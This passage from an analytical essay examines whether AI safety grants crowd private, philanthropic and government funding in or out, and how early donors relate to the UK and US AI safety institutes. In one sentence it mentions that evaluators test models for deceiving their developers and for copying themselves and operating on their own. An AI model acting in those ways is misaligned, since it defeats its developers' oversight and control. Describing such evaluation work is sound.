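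If other donors give less because a charity has stopped asking, a funder could require the charity to keep up its fundraising. On Andreoni and Payne's main estimates, this would turn the $727 loss into a gain of $45. An AI safety group with one large grant covering two years may also be tempted to ease off fundraising. Such groups often depend on a few big funders, so skipping even one application could cost them a lot of money.

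Funders can also help charities raise money from others. Hungerman, Harrison and Li (2026), in *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?*, studied a $100 million competition whose sponsor later offered publicity, introductions and advice to some of the losing applicants. They estimate that this help brought the charities more than $40 million in the following years. Smaller charities benefited most clearly. Some of the money might otherwise have gone to other charities, but the result suggests that an AI safety funder could do some good by introducing the applicants it turns down to other donors.

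### What the charity data show

De Wit and Bekkers, in *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), combined the results of earlier studies of how government support affects private giving. About two-thirds of the estimates were negative and one-third were positive. The results differed by method. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support was associated with an average of 64 cents less in donations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents. In non-experimental data, it was associated with 6 cents more.

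The experiments show how people behave when the rules are clear. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review by Bredtmann and Martínez Flores for IZA World of Labor, describes an early experiment in which students divided money with a stranger. In one version the giver started with $18 and the stranger with $2. In the other they started with $15 and $5, as if a tax had already moved $3. People who cared only about the final split would have given $3 less in the second version. Givers did give less, but the drop was smaller than $3.

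Presentation matters greatly in these experiments. Participants cut their gifts only slightly when they didn't know where a charity's outside support came from, but crowding out was complete when experimenters told them it came from a tax on their own money. Most real donors are closer to the first group, which helps explain why crowding out looks much weaker outside the laboratory.

But the field data are biased too. After a hurricane, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, so public money appears to attract private money even if it displaces some. Abigail Payne corrected for this in a 1998 study of American charities, and her estimate of crowding out rose from zero to about 50 per cent. The average of 6 cents in De Wit and Bekkers's review is therefore probably too favourable. An alarming new AI model can bias data on AI safety funding in the same way, by prompting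 both governments and private donors to give more.

Bredtmann and Martínez Flores conclude that crowding out is usually small or incomplete outside the laboratory, and that some studies find crowding in. This fits the evidence on the general public, but AI safety's established funders are few and well informed, much like participants in an experiment. Unlike those participants, they have not been taxed to pay for the grant. A moderately negative r is a reasonable first guess for established funders, while r could plausibly be zero or positive for payers new to the field.

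In one experiment in the IZA review, participants received $40 and could add to a foundation's gift of books for a child whose home had burned down. When the foundation was giving little, participants cut their own gifts by as much as it added, but when it was giving more, they cut them by less than it added. If funders behave like this, crowding out could be worst when a field is small, which is also when start-up grants have the best chance of attracting money. A laboratory experiment about books can't show which effect would be larger in AI safety.

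Donors who give less to one cause may give more to another. *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 countries and found no link between government spending and how much people gave. But in countries that spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and the arts. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the spending caused the difference, but it fits the idea that donors have a fairly fixed budget for giving and spend it where they see a gap.

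If crowding out were complete, private payers would replace public money when a government withdrew it. After large federal cuts in 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported a survey in which 87 per cent of American foundations had seen more demand for funding, but only 30 per cent had increased their payouts in response. Most of the nonprofits surveyed said the foundations' response was not enough.

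## What studies of research funding have found

Research funding is a closer comparison for AI safety spending than most charitable giving is. Economists have studied since the 1950s whether public research money attracts private money or displaces it. Most of their studies examine government funding of companies or universities. Early AI safety funding came from philanthropists who hoped governments would follow, and far fewer studies examine how philanthropic funding affects government funding.

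Studies of how public research funding affects private spending are weak evidence about how private funding affects public spending, and vice versa. A drug company may spend more on research after a public laboratory discovers something the company can sell. A health ministry has nothing to sell, so it may spend its money elsewhere when a foundation pays for the same discovery.

Many of these studies report an elasticity, the percentage change in outside effort for each 1 per cent rise in the funder's spending. To convert it into the response coefficient:

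r = elasticity × (outside effort ÷ funder's spending)

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is 1 if outsiders spend twice as much as the funder, but only 0.05 if they spend a tenth as much.

### From government to companies

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results on whether public money for research and development displaces companies' own. A third of them found net crowding out. It was much more common in studies of single firms than in studies of whole industries or countries:

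| What the researchers studied | Crowding out, US data | Crowding out, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Single firms or parts of firms | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 |
| Industries or whole economies | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 |

The review describes a company that ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next one would earn less than the money costs. A public contract for a project already high on the list displaces company money. But public money can also make projects further down the list worth doing, for example by producing knowledge they need. Some of those projects may belong to other companies, and only a study of the whole industry will include their spending.

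Studies that use industry or national totals can also overstate how much public money increases private research. Governments and companies compete for the same scientists, so public spending can push up pay and raise companies' research bills without any extra research, as Goolsbee's work suggests. Public and private spending may also both rise in good years. Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding “Crowd In” Private Funding of Science?*, found no crowding out in American science funding data, but called the estimate preliminary. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, report Diamond's estimate as 62 cents more from industry for each extra federal dollar of basic research. David and colleagues objected that Diamond's analysis had not allowed for the business cycle or shifts in federal budget policy.

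Two other studies in the review disagree for a similar reason. Levy and Terleckyj found that each dollar added to the stock of government contract research drew in 27 cents from American companies. The goods the federal government buys take more research to develop, and when Lichtenberg accounted for this, the effect disappeared. But Lichtenberg also left out some of Levy and Terleckyj's controls, so the disagreement is unresolved. David and colleagues doubted the value of looking for a single right answer across such different programmes.

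Later researchers got better evidence of cause and effect by studying public money that was allocated partly by luck. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. Its committees score applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good. In some years, a research area such as cell signalling in cancer happened to have more of its borderline applications above the cut-off, so it received extra money by chance.

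An extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more company patents in the areas it could have influenced, even after allowing for private work it displaced. Half the patents that grew out of NIH research concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so counting only patents for the original disease would have missed them. This is strong evidence that public research helps companies produce more, but weaker evidence about r, because the study measured patents and not spending. A company that builds on a public discovery might reach its patent more cheaply and spend less than before.

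In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) measured spending in 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and in French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead because governments may favour industries that are already growing. They therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which often follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When such a budget grows, aerospace gains much more than textiles because it always gets a larger share, whatever the industry's prospects that year.

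A 10 per cent rise in public research money led companies to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3.0 billion of public defence research drew in an estimated $1.9 billion from companies, which makes r about 0.64. Company research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so an estimate of r that counted only one country's companies would be too low for a funder who cares about the world total.

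The aerospace figure is rough because it applies an average response to one industry. The study controls for each industry's output, but military contractors may also do research in the hope of winning future orders, which AI safety grants don't offer. Moretti and colleagues warn that defence research may not be the most efficient way to encourage private innovation.

Companies can also take years to respond. David and colleagues describe a study by Toole in which American drug companies raised their research spending six to eight years after public basic research grew, so a check after two years would probably have missed the effect. The elasticity was about 0.5, close to the defence result.

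### From government to universities and their donors

American universities get research money from federal agencies, states, companies and donors, so researchers can compare how each funder responds to the others. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood studied life sciences funding at 272 universities over nearly a decade. Picker's *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D* reports that each extra federal dollar brought in 33 cents from other sources. Lanahan and colleagues cite a later figure of 26 cents. The response was larger at lower-ranked universities and at those that didn't award doctorates, which fits the signalling explanation for crowding in.

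Private donations follow almost the opposite pattern. By one estimate, an extra dollar of federal research money raises donations by 65 cents at research universities, but cuts them by 9 cents at universities whose highest degree is a master's and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. Both results could be true, because companies and state governments may care about a university's research, while the alumni of a small college may give for other reasons and feel less needed once federal money arrives. But with results that differ this much, a funder can't conclude that grants to little-known institutions generally attract more money than grants to famous ones.

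In *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, Gannaway, Heutel and Price studied records of every private gift to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation increased the number of gifts but reduced their average size. Other federal research money had no detectable effect on either. Whether a study finds crowding in or crowding out can therefore depend on whether it measures the number of gifts or their size.

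Lanahan and colleagues covered the widest range of subjects and funders. They analysed research spending from 2010 to 2014 in 3,460 academic fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 universities. A 1 per cent rise in federal funding was associated with rises of 0.47 per cent in funding from industry, 0.41 per cent from nonprofits and 0.22 per cent from state and local governments.

These elasticities look large but correspond to small sums, because federal agencies paid for 63 per cent of academic research, while industry, nonprofits, and state and local governments paid for only 5 or 6 per cent each. At those shares, each extra federal dollar was associated with about 4 cents from industry, 4 cents from nonprofits and 2 cents from states and localities, so r was only about 0.1.

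The same problem affects the result closest to AI. In the best-funded mathematics and computer science departments, the elasticities were about 1.2 for industry and 1.1 for nonprofits, which Lanahan and colleagues describe as "over a 1:1 return on federal funding". The return is over 1:1 only in percentage terms. In these subjects as a whole, federal agencies paid for 74 per cent of research, universities' own funds for 16 per cent, and all other funders for 10 per cent. Even an elasticity of 1.2 would therefore mean no more than about 16 cents from those other funders for each additional federal dollar.

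The estimates have technical weaknesses too. About a third of the records showed no industry money, and the researchers entered these zeros as one dollar so that they could use logarithms. The analysis would therefore treat a rise in a department's industry funding from nothing to $10,000 as a ten-thousandfold increase. The model also failed a standard statistical test of its method, although that test is unreliable for models of this kind. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

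### When federal money falls

If public research money attracts private money, cutting it could drive private money away. David and colleagues describe a study of energy research at 25 firms in which an extra federal dollar raised company spending by only 6 cents over two years, whereas losing a federal dollar reduced it by 44 cents over three. If public money instead crowds out private money, donors would probably step in when it disappears.

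The American cuts of 2025 should eventually provide a better test. So far, the most direct evidence is the survey in which most foundations had not raised their payouts, but it covers nonprofits of all kinds and doesn't separate out research.

Philanthropists would have struggled to replace a large cut in any case. *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023) estimated that philanthropy provided $21.5 billion for research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2021, about 42 per cent of the federal contribution. The Science Philanthropy Alliance, a group of research funders, put the 2023 figures at $24.2 billion from philanthropy and $58.6 billion from the federal government, according to Hujber.

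About $7.4 billion of the philanthropic total came from the annual payouts of existing endowments, which can't easily rise. The other $16.8 billion would have to grow by more than a third to make up for a 10 per cent federal cut. The new money might also go to different work. Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, found that donors strongly favour translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, and warned that they may ignore other important fields.

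Foundations' slow response therefore doesn't show whether federal money had been crowding them out. They may want to give more but be unable to do so quickly. And if donors follow federal grants because they trust the agency's reviewers, a political cut to the whole agency, unlike a grant rejection, gives them no reason to think worse of any particular laboratory.

### From private money to government

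The best evidence on how private spending affects public funding, the direction that matters most for early AI safety funding, comes from lobbying by patient groups. In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat studied lobbying on 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. They found that it worked through "soft earmarks", their term for passages in congressional budget reports that urge the NIH to study a disease. When groups spent more on lobbying for a disease, Congress tended to write more of these passages about it the following year. The NIH then tended to invite more applications to study it.

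Each soft earmark was followed a year later by roughly 18 per cent more money for such invited research. Funding for research that scientists had proposed themselves rose less, and the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lobbying had no detectable effect separate from the earmarks. A disease's total NIH funding rose by about 6 per cent per earmark, but the evidence for this increase was weaker. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* put the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks at 3 to 15 per cent of new NIH spending on rare diseases.

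Patient groups may lobby harder when a disease is killing more people or after a scientific breakthrough, and either could attract NIH money without any lobbying. To account for this, Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time and controlled for deaths and publications. But lobbyists may hear of a promising result before it shows up in publication counts. Hegde and Sampat suggest that this could make lobbying useful, because lobbying was more likely to be associated with changes in NIH funding where the scientific opportunities were good.

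The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best found a much larger ratio. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) used data on 53 diseases over 19 years, beginning in 1989. On average, every $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research support the next year (The Dish, *The Disease Lobbies*, 2013). That support includes money from the Department of Defense as well as the NIH (Mic, *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*). Disease advocacy grew rapidly during the study period, and the number of large nonprofits in the field rose from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003 (Healio, 2012).

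Taken at face value, Best's ratio gives an r of 25, but it is closer to leverage than to a response coefficient. Lobbying and research budgets could both have grown because a disease was attracting more attention, and The Dish notes that the data can't separate cause from effect. The $1,000 also excludes what patient groups spend on publicity and organising.

If lobbying did move the money, it seldom took it from other diseases, according to *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019). If each disease's gain had come from other diseases, r would have been high for each patient group but zero for medical research as a whole. Campaigns did best while the NIH budget was growing, when Congress could favour one disease without cutting another. But advocates also presented patients as helpless victims, which may have reduced support for diseases that people blame on the patient's habits, such as liver cancer.

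Patient groups were paying to ask the government for money, but much philanthropy pays for the work itself, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Heutel did not detect an effect of private donations on government grants, but there may have been one. The estimates in an earlier version of the study pointed towards crowding out but were too imprecise to be conclusive. In the studies of American higher education, private giving reduced public subsidies.

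A single foundation can therefore both lower and raise public spending. Its funding for a laboratory may make public money seem less necessary, while its funding for policy work may help persuade officials to spend more.

Crowding out is most likely if governments deliberately spend where private funders don't. Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025) compared NIH funding with company drug trials for 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019 in *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*. Companies ran fewer trials on diseases that kill Black Americans at relatively high rates, even when the analysis accounted for the number of deaths, the scientific opportunities and the likely revenue. The NIH spent more on those diseases, but its extra money offset only about 10 per cent of the estimated shortfall in company spending.

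The economists don't claim that the NIH was reacting to the companies, and it may have favoured these diseases for other reasons. If it was reacting, it added only about 10 cents for each missing private dollar. That would suggest mild crowding out (r of perhaps −0.1) if private money later arrived, though the NIH might respond quite differently to a foundation than to a drug company.

### How far the results apply to AI safety

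Patient groups were trying to influence an agency that already had a large budget. The first AI safety philanthropists often had to argue for public programmes that did not yet exist, so the lobbying studies are a poor guide to their chances. The studies are more useful now that Britain has an AI Security Institute and the National Science Foundation has funded safety research, because officials who already run a grant programme can add a topic to the next call for applications. If the money for that topic comes out of other research, however, the benefit depends on what that research would have achieved.

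The evidence from federal cuts is less reassuring for AI safety, because the field is small enough for philanthropists to replace government funding, which they couldn't do for American science as a whole. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than 17 times what the National Science Foundation had announced for safety research over 2023 and 2024. A ministry looking for savings could reasonably expect a foundation to replace the money it cut.

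Elasticities are also hard to use in a small field. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on safety research and companies spend $200 million. An elasticity of 0.5 would make r equal to 10, which is hard to believe. The defence estimate comes from industries where governments were major funders, so it doesn't show that a minor funder could move companies' budgets by the same percentage.

Experienced safety researchers are scarce, which is a problem for every result measured in dollars. If a company responds to a grant by paying more for the same few people, r will be positive even though nobody does more work. The patent study is less vulnerable to this because it measures what companies produced.

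The wealth of the frontier developers also weakens the comparison with defence. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money may attract company money by covering the fixed cost of a laboratory or by helping firms that can't borrow. Neither kind of help matters much to a company as rich as Anthropic. Developers could still build on published safety research, as drug companies built on NIH research. They might do so faster than the six to eight years in Toole's study because they don't have to run clinical trials. But drug companies could patent and sell the results, whereas developers have a similar incentive only where safety work makes their products more useful or easier to sell.

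AI safety is also more contested than medical research, which Best found did better in budget fights than more redistributive and controversial programmes. Requests for safety research funding might benefit from similar goodwill. Requests for rules that would cost AI companies money are likely to meet organised opposition, so the disease studies are a much weaker guide to whether they would succeed. Even for research funding, those studies may overstate the chances of success in the United States today, because disease campaigns did best when the NIH budget was growing.

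## Whether one philanthropist's grant displaces another's

When one donor funds a safety group, a philanthropist who gives that group less as a result will usually give more to a different safety group. Donors call this funging, from "fungible", meaning interchangeable. Because the philanthropist who keeps the money has similar aims, the first donor loses only the difference in value between the two grants, which is usually less than the loss from ordinary crowding out.

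### Giving to a group with a fixed budget

Suppose a safety group needs $1 million for the year, and a large foundation has promised to cover whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $100,000, the foundation gives $900,000 instead of $1 million and spends the $100,000 it saved on the next AI safety proposal on its list. The group's budget stays the same. If a dollar does 10 units of good at the group and 8 at the next proposal, the small donor has added 8 units per dollar, a fifth less than if the foundation had not cut its grant. Here r is −1 for the group, because the foundation gives it a dollar less for each dollar the donor gives, and 0 for AI safety as a whole, because the foundation's total spending on the field doesn't change.

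The loss is larger when the donors disagree. A donor who thinks AI control is the only useful kind of safety research might value the foundation's next grant, to a policy group, at 2 instead of 8. In that donor's view, funging wastes most of the gift.

The foundation might also not spend the $100,000 soon. If it already funds every good proposal it knows of, or its staff have no time to look for more, the money will stay in its endowment. That is plausible in a field with only a few dozen grantmakers. A foundation that plans to give away its whole fortune will spend the money eventually, but by then new donors may have funded the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion by mid-2026, and that the new wealth from AI companies could bring in that much every year.

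### The case against small donations

Some people conclude that small donors can achieve little in a field with a large, careful funder. They reason that a small donation to a group the funder supports mostly saves the funder money, and that a group the funder has turned down is probably not very good.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because saving the funder money is about as useful as adding to its budget. A donor who trusts the funder should be fairly content with that outcome. The second half assumes that the funder can support everything good, but it may lack the staff to assess a $5,000 request or may avoid a project to protect its reputation. A small donor who knows an obscure researcher well can also have better information than a foundation reading an application.

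Small donors could instead deliberately look for gaps. In *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, Ariel Simnegar imagines ten people who each invest $1 million of a shared fund. Nine choose only shares. The tenth, Alice, wants the whole fund to be 70 per cent shares and 30 per cent bonds, so she should put her entire $1 million into bonds, even though she prefers shares. Simnegar thinks donors should likewise give to whatever the largest funders neglect most, even if it isn't their favourite cause.

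A commenter replied with a larger example. Of 100 investors, half want only shares and half want an even split between shares and bonds. If each follows their own preference, the fund ends up with 75 per cent shares, a fair compromise. But if those who want an even split put everything into bonds to offset the others, the fund is split evenly, as they wanted. Everyone then has a reason to hide their plans. Simnegar agreed that secrecy would be a terrible habit for donors, but pointed out that any attempt to avoid funging creates the same temptation.

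The objection doesn't apply when the large funder wants someone else to take over. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has withdrawn from some areas for reasons other than their value. The commenter quoted Moskovitz as being "explicitly pro-funding by others" in those areas.

### When an outside dollar brings in the large funder's money

A small donation can also increase what the large funder gives. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want to get less than half of their money from any single source. A group at that limit can't accept more from Coefficient Giving until someone else gives more. Coefficient Giving says an outside dollar can then allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more.

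If a group will take at most a share s of its income from one funder, each dollar from other sources lets it accept up to s ÷ (1 − s) dollars from that funder. That is $1 for a limit of one half, 67 cents for 40 per cent and 50 cents for one third. If the rule is that the funder must provide a minority of the group's income, its share has to be below half, so each outside dollar lets the group accept at most $1 from it.

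The unlocked dollar isn't free, because Good Ventures would probably have spent it on another grant. With the same values of 10 for the group and 8 for the next proposal, the net value formula gives 10 + 1 × (10 − 8) = 12. An apparent doubling therefore makes the donation only a fifth more valuable:

| How the large funder responds to a $100,000 donation | Change in the group's income | Change in money for the funder's other grants | Value per donated dollar |
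|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $100,000 less | None | $100,000 more | 8 |
| Gives the same | $100,000 more | None | 10 |
| Gives $100,000 more | $200,000 more | $100,000 less | 12 |

The limit also has to be what is holding the group back. If the group has no use for more money, or another donor was about to fill the gap, the donation doesn't bring in any additional funding.

Such limits can't hold for most of Coefficient Giving's spending. By Manifund's count, it supplied $409 million of the $566 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or about 72 per cent. The others gave $157 million. Even if all of that went to groups that got less than half of their money from these funders through Coefficient Giving, those groups could have received no more than $157 million from it. At least $252 million must therefore have gone to groups that relied on it for half or more. Some of them may also have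 had government or commercial income, but many are probably still over the limit.

Grantees have good reasons to want several funders. The research group FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that having several helps it stay independent, offer researchers long-term jobs and cope if the funding climate changes. Large funders sometimes withdraw support. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, $2.59 million for the forum and new projects. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes a further $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the nonprofit's other work.

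But having several funders offers less protection if they all lose money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies. A group that gets less than a third of its budget from any one funder could still lose most of its income if AI shares crashed.

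### Can outside donors do two to five times as much good?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending, meaning the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still funds. It gave four reasons.

Good Ventures declines to fund some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. A right-of-centre policy group also gains credibility from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European donors. Such a group may benefit greatly from another donor's money even if it has no use for more from Good Ventures.

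Another reason is that Coefficient Giving makes mistakes. It admits it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had kept paying for some of this work. This is a good argument for donors who think independently, but a weaker one for following Coefficient Giving's recommendations, because they come from the same staff, who may have the same blind spots.

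The last reason, that AI safety is underfunded as a whole, doesn't support the claim. Underfunding would make Good Ventures' marginal dollar more valuable too, so it can't explain why an outside dollar does several times as much good as one of theirs.

The post doesn't show how staff arrived at 2 to 5. Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the answer, since it already advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and uses the post to invite others who give at least $250,000 a year. However, the claim reflects poorly on its own marginal grants. The advantage is much more plausible for a conservative policy group that Good Ventures won't fund than for a technical laboratory that it will.

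The multiple may also have changed since then. Coefficient Giving's commitments have roughly tripled, which has probably made its marginal grants less valuable and the multiple larger. But new donors have probably funded some of the best outside opportunities, which would make the multiple smaller.

### Whether a dominant funder deters other donors

A donor who sees that one foundation funds most of a field may assume that it will fund anything good. That belief can deter donors from giving even when it is wrong, especially experienced donors who can see what the foundation usually funds. Some donors may also avoid a policy group funded mostly by one billionaire because they don't want to join that billionaire's project.

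The same foundation can reassure new donors, who may take its grant as a sign of quality, as donors seem to have done in Kryvoruchko's Canadian data. They can also rely on its staff's knowledge instead of hiring their own team.

When donors rely on one funder's judgement, both its grants and its refusals influence them. If Good Ventures turns down a group for political reasons, other donors may think the group is bad. Coefficient Giving can prevent some of this damage by explaining the refusal to them, as it does when it recommends such groups to the donors it advises.

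### Matching offers

In a matching offer, a funder promises to add money for every dollar that others give. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered one-for-one matches to help grantees find more donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, made matching a regular part of its process in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding, of which about $9.7 million, or 28 per cent, was matching pledges. The fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, which had to raise outside money to claim $719,000 of that.

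The rules make it easy to claim a match without attracting new donors. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a donation counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge or had never heard of the pledge, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. The donor can be another large foundation. Applicants may exclude their regular large donors from the match, but they don't have to. A group could therefore claim its whole pledge using donations it had already been promised, in which case r would be 0.

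The fund nevertheless favours applicants who ask for a match. Its software divides the value of the grant plus the outside money needed to claim it by the value of the grant alone, then multiplies the applicant's scores by the result. If every dollar is equally useful and the group claims the full amount, a one-for-one pledge doubles the scores, and a pledge of 25 cents per outside dollar multiplies them by five. This treats leverage as a response coefficient, as if the pledge had caused all the outside giving it matches. The software also accounts for how much of the pledge a group is likely to claim, so a group whose donors have already promised to give could get a bigger boost than one that has to find new donors.

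The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that matching can draw in more outside money, but gives no figures. A match might well persuade people to give sooner, or to choose one group over another. It raises total giving to AI safety only if donors would otherwise have spent their money on something else, and if the funder is willing to withhold the matching money when they don't give. If Tallinn would give any unclaimed matching money to other safety groups, the match changes which groups he supports but not how much he gives in total.

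### Grants that depend on a minimum

Some donors offer money only if other donors give a set amount first. Lightcone Infrastructure launched a platform for donors in 2026, and Habryka (2026) announced in *Lightcone Commons* that Tallinn would put $10 million into its first round if others put in $10 million. Such offers can break a deadlock in which nobody wants to pay for only part of a project, such as half a laboratory.

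The platform's tentative list showed about $14.3 million from other funders, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. If the offer was all or nothing, Moskovitz was the only one of them whose withdrawal alone would have put Tallinn's money at risk. If an anonymous donor of $3 million had withdrawn, the rest would still have exceeded the threshold by $1.3 million. The condition may have helped to recruit all of these funders. But most of the money came from people and funds that already gave to AI safety, so the condition probably did more to bring their money onto the platform than to increase their total giving.

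### Splitting the bill

Investors like to get into a good company early because each dollar buys a larger share. Donors have the opposite incentive, as Lightcone Commons points out. A donor who gives last can let others pay for the projects everyone likes and spend their own money on the ones only they like. If every donor waits, a group that several of them admire may run out of money.

Lightcone Commons deals with this by fixing the shares in advance. Each funder ranks the projects it wants to support, or the evaluators whose choices it trusts, and says how much each should get. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the amounts they are giving away in that round. In Habryka's example, one funder wants a project to have up to $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

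If the first funder has $9 million to give and the second has $1 million, the first pays $90,000 and the second pays $60,000. Without the second funder, the first would have paid the full $100,000. The second funder's $60,000 therefore gives the project $50,000 more and saves the first funder $10,000. Some funging remains, but the second funder can no longer avoid its $10,000 share by waiting.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an older version of the system, called the S-Process. Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and funders decide how much to trust each evaluator. In the 2025 round, the process combined the opinions of twelve evaluators but didn't have to divide the cost of grants between donors, because Tallinn was the only funder.

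Splitting the cost of a project doesn't by itself increase total giving. In the example, the funders have $10 million between them either way. The platform argues that splitting costs can still increase giving, because philanthropists cut back when they feel they are paying more than their fair share. That sounds plausible, but the platform offers no figures. Its fees are a definite cost, at 5 per cent on top of each grant, or about $1 million on a $20 million round before any discounts for large funders.

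The system could also make crowding out easier. Funders can see each other's plans and change their own budgets until everyone approves the final list. If a new donor arrives with $2 million, the others can fund projects further down their lists or take $2 million out of the round.

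## Whether early spending helped bring about the government AI institutes

Early AI safety donors often hoped that governments would follow them, and in November 2023 Britain and the United States both launched institutes to test advanced AI models. The British institute drew heavily on researchers and organisations that philanthropists had supported. Those links are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that either government would have done less without the donors' money.

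### How Britain set up its institute

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2023 the British government had set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design it, according to TIME. Its design followed that of the government's Covid vaccine taskforce, and it started with £100 million in funding. Ministers asked it to lead safety research and help Britain seize the technology's opportunities, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

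Safety soon became the taskforce's main job. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May 2023 between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After they had discussed economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks. He asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he persuaded them to let the taskforce test their models before release.

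The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in more than 50 AI companies. In April 2023 he warned in the Financial Times that the race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy humanity. The government appointed him two months later. In September it renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's tests would cover everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

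The Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said security had always been the institute's focus, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had also worked on social harms and invited grant applications on them.

### What philanthropists had already paid for

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had 50 years of combined experience. The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

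The taskforce also relied on outside partners. It had 11 by the end of October 2023 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), and at least four of them depended mainly on donations: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and ARC Evals. Apollo looks for signs that models are deceiving their developers. ARC Evals, now called METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release to see whether they could copy themselves and operate on their own. Several other partners, including Faculty, Advai and Trail of Bits, were commercial firms.

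Some of the taskforce's advisers and researchers had similar links. Paul Christiano, who sat on its advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist organisations, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). He had also helped bring a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by another adviser, Yoshua Bengio.

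Byline Times presented these links as possible conflicts of interest. The same facts can support a claim of crowding in, but some of them suggest influences other than philanthropy. Google had given Mila $10 million, about four times as much as the Open Philanthropy grant. Three of the seven founding members of the advisory board were national security officials.

Think tanks also supplied people. Jade Leung, now the institute's vice-chair, joined from OpenAI and had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with philanthropic funding. GovAI reports that people from its training programmes were still joining the institute in 2025.

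### The American institute

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. By January 2025 its budget was about a tenth of the British institute's, according to TIME. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

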